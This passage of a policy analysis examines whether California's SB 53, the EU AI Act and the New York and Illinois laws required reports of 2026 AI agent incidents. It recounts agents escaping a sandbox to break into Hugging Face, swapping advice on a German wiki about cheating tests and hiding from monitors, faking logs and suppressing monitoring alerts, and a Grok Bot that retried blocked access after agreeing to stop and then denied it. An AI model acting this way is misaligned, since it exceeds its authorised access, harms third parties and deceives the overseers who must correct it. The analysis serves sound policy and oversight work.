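A reporting rule also has to settle what to count. AISI treats this whole episode as one incident and lists 19 actions, most of which came from a single line of activity by one agent. It found no resulting harm, so much of the episode looks like a hazard under the OECD's definitions, although AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

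### OpenAI's agents on other people's websites

At least one of OpenAI's other cases arose outside a hacking test. On 20 July, the day before its Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI itself revealed that it had paused a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, as a message board for roughly two months. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) draws on work by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents, which exchanged advice on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators noticed the pages and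 began deleting them in June, and one agent then pointed the others to a backup page.

The public learned of this from Reuters on 4 September. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, describes it as a previously undisclosed incident from May, which means it became public 96 to 126 days later. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared, and did not say when it had found out. The evidence that it knew earlier is strong but partly circumstantial. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The Nightingale researchers also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses looked at the site.

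On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. A regulator may therefore have known about the case before the public did, though US legislators apparently did not. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face intrusion he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about a "more sprawling and significant campaign" to evade safeguards than the company had previously disclosed.

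Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI explained why it had treated the two cases differently. The company said it had historically handled misalignment as a research question, to be written up in publications such as system cards, which describe a model's tests. It handled Hugging Face as a security incident because the agents had affected OpenAI's own security and that of others. There is some logic to this, since anyone can edit a wiki and it is debatable whether the agents broke into anything. But somebody had to clean up the site, and the agents were using it to avoid oversight. A rule based on unauthorised access might exclude the wiki case, while a rule based on agents evading their operator's controls would probably include it.

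The Australian case involved a much more sensitive target. On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The case went to a hearing in Australia on 6 October. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the target as a national healthcare database and reports that the agent was doing research when it got in. Whether the agent also read patients' records matters a lot under ordinary privacy law, but less under a rule about loss of control, because the agent had entered a government system either way.

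The agent accessed the portal more than three weeks before other agents entered Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed this access in June, it would have had a much clearer warning than a message board on its own server.

OpenAI's agents also tried to hack US government websites. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, attributes this to the company, unnamed sources, and stories that Reuters and The New York Times published on or around 25 September. It is hard to decide whether a reporting rule should cover failed attempts. Government websites are common targets for automated probing, and an agency that blocked an attempt would have little reason to investigate it. But the attempt would matter to the developer, because it would show that its agents will try to get into government systems without being told to.

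Mills mentions another September disclosure, in which OpenAI agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. This is the closest of these cases to an ordinary data breach, because it exposed the data of OpenAI's own customers. Existing breach laws might apply, depending on what the images showed.

These disclosures came out of a review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face intrusion. The company said on 25 September that it had notified dozens of outside parties. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations had been notified by 26 September. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data and expects the work to take months. The Hugging Face intrusion remains the most severe case it has found. OpenAI is reviewing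 the activity in order of its effect on third parties, and told ITPro that it also intends to examine minor abuse such as spam. This order is reasonable, but an organisation with a small problem may wait longest to hear about it.

### Attempts that a customer blocked

A more recent case involves Grok Bot, an xAI assistant that can work in the background. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that two of these agents made 31 unapproved attempts over five days to reach email, calendars and other services at NewCore, a security company. One employee turned down the bot's offers of recurring work four times in an afternoon. It agreed to stop, then tried again the next morning. When an employee asked about its activity, it denied making any requests. NewCore routes its employees' agents through its own gateway, which blocked all 31 attempts.

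NewCore noticed the attempts and made them public. It had a commercial reason to do so, since the story shows that its product works, but xAI confirmed that the requests came from a background check-in feature, not a software flaw. xAI now lets organisations switch the feature off, though it stays on by default. NewCore's employees had chosen to use Grok Bot, so this is not quite an action against a third party. It is still a useful test for a reporting rule, because the agents acted against a user's explicit instructions while the product was working as xAI had designed it.

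### How long disclosure took

The table covers the cases for which at least one delay can be worked out, with Hugging Face for comparison. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range.

| Case | First known action (2026) | Operator learned of it | Third party told | Public told | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July; it had already detected the intrusion | 21 July | 10 days from the action, 1 from discovery |
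| Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July | 27 July; one not reached | 30 July | 91–120 days from the earliest action, 6 from discovery |
| OpenAI's test with Irregular | Not given | 29 July | Date not given | 4 August | 6 days from discovery |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July | Before publication | By 4 August | Up to 10 days from the action, 7 from discovery |
| Google's test with Irregular | May | Not known | Not known | September | 93–152 days from the action |
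| German wiki | May | Not known | Moderators noticed by June | 4 September | 96–126 days from the action |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | By 24 September | Up to 98 days from the action, up to 54 from discovery |

When operators disclosed an incident soon after learning of it, they did so within a week. Most of the long delays built up before the operators knew of the incidents, while nobody was looking at the transcripts. This doesn't show that the companies were open about what they knew, because the short delays come from cases they chose to publish. The wiki case has no discovery date, though OpenAI staff reportedly knew about it for weeks. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian government between 10 and 40 days after learning of the access. The 70-day median in Manifold Security's data falls between the two groups in the table.

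Excluding Hugging Face, these cases became public through about a dozen separate disclosures. The operator clearly disclosed the case first in five: Anthropic's two, OpenAI's test with Irregular, OpenAI's GitHub case, and the UK institute's exercise. Outsiders clearly reported first in three, with The Information reporting on Meta, Reuters on the wiki, and NewCore on Grok Bot. The order is harder to tell for the others, partly because company statements and press stories appeared within a day or so of each other. At least four of the disclosures involved Irregular and a fifth involved a government tester, so in many of the known cases the developer was not the only organisation with relevant records.

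Like Manifold's data, this list leaves out undisclosed cases, so it cannot show how often such incidents happen. Mills's sources say OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something an evaluator would consider problematic. That figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is not a count of intrusions. Most episodes are not known to have caused harm. But OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations, and the public knows what happened to only a few of them.

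A developer's silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened. In the week of OpenAI's July disclosure, KQED listed Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had revealed no such incidents, but cautioned that some might still have occurred. Both companies have since confirmed incidents, and Google's models had entered three companies' systems two months before KQED's article.

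## Did California's law require a report?

OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion under California law. The state's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of its four categories of incident require deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and the intrusion caused none of these. The fourth category concerns models that deceive their developers. It is less clear whether this category covers the intrusion, and two press accounts misread an exception for safety tests.

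### Who must report, and what

The duty falls on "frontier developers", which the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an experimental model built on top of a very large one would qualify.

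Developers must report incidents involving any of their frontier models, released or not, and must state whether the incident involved internal use. The duty applies no matter who was running the model. If a contractor such as Irregular runs a test and the model breaks into another company's systems, the developer may have to report it once it finds out, but the contractor has no duty to report.

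A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
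- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or which causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion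 or theft if a human did it.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, however imminent the danger. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and starts interfering with hospital equipment. The loss-of-control category does not apply until a patient is injured. Unless the model has also deceived its developer, there is no critical safety incident before then, so the deadline does not apply.

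A report can be very short, since it need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The developer may amend it later. Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Hugging Face or the moderators of the German wiki could therefore have filed one. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

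These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Only the Attorney General can sue over a failure to report, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. This penalty applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million including affiliates. Smaller frontier developers must also report but do not face it. For any company the penalty covers, the maximum per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

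The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists ways legislators had weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The law's whistleblower provisions still contain a slightly wider definition, under which theft of a model's weights counts even if it damages only property. A company's safety staff may therefore have legal protection when they work on risks that the company does not have to report.

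### The categories that require harm

The law's loss-of-control and model-weights categories do not apply to the July events, because nobody has reported a death or bodily injury. The events do fit the ordinary meaning of "loss of control". OpenAI's agents left the environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

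The intrusion comes closer to the catastrophic-risk category. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which matches two of the three items on the law's list, but the harm was not on the scale the category requires. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that this category does not apply either, and describes the monetary harm as limited. Someone could argue that any harm is enough once a model has done one of the listed things. This seems strained, because a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it is hard to see how such a risk could materialise in an incident that fell far short of both.

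Arnold and Llerena object that the government would learn little new from a law that requires reports only of mass harm. A disaster that killed 50 people would be in the news within hours.

### The exception for evaluations

KQED's July article left out the law's deception category. It said that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local mentioned deceptive behaviour, but described the whole reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

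The exception for tests is much narrower than either account suggests, because it appears only in the deception category. If a model escaped during a test and someone died as a result, the developer would still have to report it under the loss-of-control category.

Even within the deception category, the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to get round its controls. A clear example would be a test that gives a model the chance to switch off its own monitoring and then asks whether it did. Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably falls outside the exception, because ExploitGym measures hacking ability and nothing suggests that its designers planned for an attack on a real company.

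OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the safeguards removed invites evasion, because real attackers try to hide from the target's defenders. But in such a test the defenders belong to the practice target, and the monitoring that mattered here was OpenAI's own. The argument also wouldn't cover the first attempts to reach the internet through the package server, which happened before July, during a training run rather than an evaluation.

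The misreading matters beyond this case because many of the 2026 intrusions happened during tests. If the exception covered the whole law, developers could lawfully leave almost all of those unreported, including any that killed someone.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents' conduct qualified. The agents had got round their developer's restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But they might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to conceal what they did.

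More evidence came out on 26 August. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left each other secret messages. This makes it much easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI.

The faked logs still do not settle the matter, because the purpose of the deception counts. If an agent faked its log to get a better score, it deceived OpenAI about a test result. The law counts only deception that subverts controls or monitoring, so the fakes would matter most if they hid forbidden activity from the people or programs watching for it. Much of the most harmful conduct did not involve deceiving OpenAI. The agents exploited a flaw to take over the package server, and they entered Hugging Face's systems partly with stolen credentials, which would have misled Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

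In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, made the broader allegation that OpenAI had developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he proved this about the July agents, it would largely meet the deception condition. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

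### Did the intrusion demonstrate greater catastrophic risk?

This is the hardest condition to meet, and Arnold and Llerena give the main reasons. Autonomous hacking ability makes an agent's actions potentially more serious, but so do most improvements in AI models. The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the law. The condition also uses the word "increased", and OpenAI could argue that the intrusion revealed an existing risk without adding to it.

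However, the condition concerns risk, so the absence of catastrophic harm does not settle whether a report was required. The agents did two of the things on the law's list against a real company, and about 700 of them took part. Arnold and Llerena note that people sometimes dismissed earlier examples of models cheating as contrived. The Hugging Face case is much harder to dismiss. It is strong evidence that agents will attack an outside company without being told to, but weaker evidence that they could do a billion dollars in damage.

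The legislature also directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which supports reporting in doubtful cases. Its findings describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. A court could use this instruction and the findings to resolve an ambiguity, but it could not ignore a condition that the legislature wrote into the definition.

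The evidence published in August supports a reasonable argument that there was deception, and the exception for evaluations probably does not apply. The main dispute is over catastrophic risk. A cautious developer would have filed a report, but a court would probably hesitate to penalise one that did not.

Arnold and Llerena see a more basic problem with the category, which is that it is often impossible to tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether an incident points to greater risk, without the information a report is supposed to produce. Early in an investigation, a developer that does not yet understand what its agents did could honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

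Two other disclosures may fit the deception category better. Agents on the German wiki exchanged advice on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Mission Local states that SB 53 did not cover the wiki case either, but that depends on whether agents acted on the advice and what risk this showed. Bonta's suit also cites an October disclosure. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in it that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exception would apply only if this happened in a test designed to provoke it. Suppressing an alert certainly subverts monitoring, but it is debatable whether it is a "deceptive technique".

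### What the state concluded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. In September a spokesperson for the office told the outlet that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

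The spokesperson's statement is correct, but the published remarks leave unclear which condition the office thought this incident did not meet. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so the evidence about faked logs was not yet public. His conclusion was reasonable given what the public knew at the time. The September statement came after those reports, and it would be useful to know whether the office had reconsidered the deception category because of them.

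The office's opinion also does not bind anyone in court, because the Attorney General enforces the law. Bonta's suit does not appear to test the reporting duty directly. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the suit's claims as public nuisance and unfair competition. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so it could still matter to OpenAI even if the company had no duty to report.

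In the Hugging Face case, a duty to report would have added little. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents, the deadline would have been 4 August. OpenAI told the public about the intrusion on 21 July, in more detail than the law requires. A duty would have mattered more in the wiki case, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters wrote about it.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If so, an absence of reports would be consistent with full compliance. Outsiders cannot check, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. That summary should show whether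 the office has reviewed any incidents, but the information will be anonymised, so it may not help anyone decide whether a particular developer should have reported one.

### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

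The text of SB 1047 largely supports him. It would have required developers to report "artificial intelligence safety incidents" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. These incidents included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both descriptions fit the July events well, and neither required injury or deception. The definition had no exception for evaluations.

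But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The damage threshold is half of SB 53's $1 billion, but this condition raises the same problem as the one about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at a company that hosts AI models did not demonstrably make such a disaster more likely. Wiener's claim is plausible, and the case for a report would have been clearly stronger than under SB 53, but he is more confident than the text allows.

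SB 1047 would also have required annual audits by outside firms. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that mandatory audits and additional safety measures could have helped prevent such incidents. His claim is harder to assess because it depends on whether an auditor would have noticed a shared credential and a badly protected package server.

Newsom's office replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true of the reporting duty. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That review does not cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", the definitions that decided the Hugging Face case. The Office of Emergency Services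 can make rules that let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard instead, but the law gives it no express power to widen the categories, so California would need new legislation to do that.

### Proposed changes

In September, Newsom issued an order that CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

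CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could matter in cases like the wiki incident, where unnamed employees were the first to say that the company had known for weeks.

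The shorter deadline alone would not have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. OpenAI made its public announcement within 48 hours of the discovery anyway. Which new events the state would add to that category matters more than the deadline.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published eight days before the recommendations, points to the same weakness. It describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. It calls the law a "critical first step" but says California will need to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. It also lists how officials sort through incident information among the early choices that will shape the system for years. The Hugging Face case is a poor result by the report's own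 standard, because it produced a great deal of evidence about AI risk and, on the state's reading, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to provide any of it.

By late November the changes to SB 53 were still proposals. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted passed before he left office. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

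## What do other laws and codes require?

EU rules gave OpenAI a much stronger reason to report the Hugging Face intrusion than California's rules did, and OpenAI reported it to the EU. New York and Illinois have passed laws that copy California's definition of a critical safety incident and shorten the reporting deadline, but neither law was in force in July 2026. Older rules on cyberattacks and data breaches mostly make the organisation that suffered the intrusion, here Hugging Face, responsible for reporting it.

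### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act, like the OECD's vocabulary, defines incidents by the harm they cause. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
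- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Two duties rely on this definition. One, in Article 73, applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty partly as an early warning system for the national authorities that supervise these products. The law firm Freshfields gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A hacking test inside an AI company is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 almost certainly did not apply in July.

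Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

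The intrusion killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. It may have seriously harmed property, since agents took control of machines and copied four private code repositories, and Hugging Face had to investigate and replace credentials. Copying private datasets could also count if they contained personal data, because protection of that data is a fundamental right in the EU. The argument is reasonable but uncertain, because the Act does not specify how much property damage is serious. It is still easier to make than the argument under California's law, because the Act does not require deception, 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

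### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet the Act's safety and security duties. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company that follows it is complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

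The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
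- 15 days for the remaining kinds of harm.

The July events fit the five-day category well. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July. That report could have been incomplete, because the Code lets the company report what it knows and record what is missing. OpenAI would then have had to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

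However, the Act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company could argue that the Code's five-day deadline applies only when a breach also causes one of the listed harms. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts major cybersecurity breaches among the Code's serious incidents. This reading seems closer to what the signatories agreed to, since a separate category for cyberattacks would otherwise add little to the Code. Meta did not agree to the Code, so whether it had to report the intrusion by its Muse Spark model depends on the Act's list.

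According to act legal, a report under the Code should also include patterns from the company's monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses. The May message board and the 27 June alert could therefore have appeared in a report to the AI Office, but only after the serious incident that they preceded.

### Does the Act reach a model used only inside the company?

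The AI Act mainly regulates products, so it is hard to apply to a model that escapes from a company's own test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so on a plain reading the Act does not apply to it.

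But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part in the attack. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the version in the test, with its reduced safeguards, was a different model from the one customers use. They treat a provider's development of a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

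The Act's preamble offers some support for covering unreleased models too. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and recital 115 says that a serious incident should be reported if "the development or use of the model" causes it. But recital 97 also repeats the exception for research before release. A court can use the preamble to interpret the Act's articles, but not to override them.

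Commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch's view is more convincing, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If only the research model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a respectable argument for not reporting, even though Hugging Face would have suffered much the same damage.

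Anthropic's July announcement covered break-ins by Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, and by an internal research model. Because of the same distinction, Anthropic might have had to report only the break-ins by Opus 4.7 on a narrow reading of the Act.

### What OpenAI told the Commission

On 31 July, Commission officials said that they "have been informed by the two providers of incidents bilaterally before they become public", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* adds that the officials left open a more formal follow-up. OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, so its informal notice came within the Code's five days. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and published on 30 July, so its notice could have come before or after the deadline.

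OpenAI also filed a formal report. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed its arrival on 7 September. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) linked the report to the German wiki, which was in the news that week. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published 11 days later, instead reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion but not of the wiki case. Regnier did not identify the incident in his quoted remarks, and Euractiv's account is more specific, so the Commission probably did not receive a report about the wiki. This removes the main reason to think that a regulator knew about that case before the public did.

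Euractiv also describes a case involving RubyGems, an online registry of software written in the Ruby language. Independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal incident report.

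Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but the company's position is defensible on the public evidence, because nobody has shown that either case caused serious harm of a kind the Act lists. The wiki's moderators had to clean up thousands of pages, which is a burden but probably not serious harm to property.

The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced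 models. A separate set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Neither set was publicly tied to a particular intrusion.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, so investigators may have to decide whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, this is a far stronger incentive than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

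Outsiders have fewer ways to report under the Act than under California's law. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. People who work with the provider can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on the provider's model can file a complaint. The moderators of the German wiki belong to neither group. They could still write to the Commission, but under California's law they would have had a reporting form.

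### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. Both keep its four categories, the deception category's exception for evaluations, and the thresholds for catastrophic risk.

New York chose its current text over a broader version that legislators had passed in 2025. That version covered a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" and critical failures of technical or administrative controls, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It resembled California's vetoed SB 1047 and described the Hugging Face events better than the current text does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports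 that California's language replaced much of the bill as part of an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul.

The legislators did win a faster deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts that Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only when an incident had definitely happened. The three laws now differ as follows:

- California requires a report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident".
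- New York allows 72 hours from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.
- Illinois allows 72 hours and uses only the reasonable-belief wording.

The last difference is small, because a developer that has determined that an incident happened also reasonably believes it did. The difference from California matters more, because a developer in New York or Illinois that found faked activity logs could not wait for a full investigation if it already had good reason to think the other conditions were met. New York and Illinois keep California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent danger.

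New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them to the Attorney General where appropriate. In Illinois, developers report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General at the same time, so a potential prosecutor receives every report. New York's penalties for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold.

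Neither law covered the July intrusion, because both take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, five days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The same events in 2027 would raise the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk as under California's law. If they qualified, and reasonable belief dated from 20 July, a report would be due on 23 July.

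New York's law is further limited to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". GPT-5.6 Sol should easily qualify because it is on general sale. The research model might not, if OpenAI developed and ran it entirely elsewhere. OpenAI could argue this even though New York, unlike the EU, has no general exception for unreleased models and asks whether an incident involved internal use.

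On 4 September, the lawmakers who wrote the three state laws responded jointly to the intrusion. *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (KTVU, 2026) reports that they called it a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to negotiate a safety framework that third parties could verify. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but did not present the framework as a replacement for legislation.

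### Cybersecurity and data-breach rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rule, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, applies only to companies listed on US markets. It covers material incidents, which are roughly those a reasonable investor would consider important. The incident must also be an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" the company's own information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was a listed company in July, so the rule did not apply to them.

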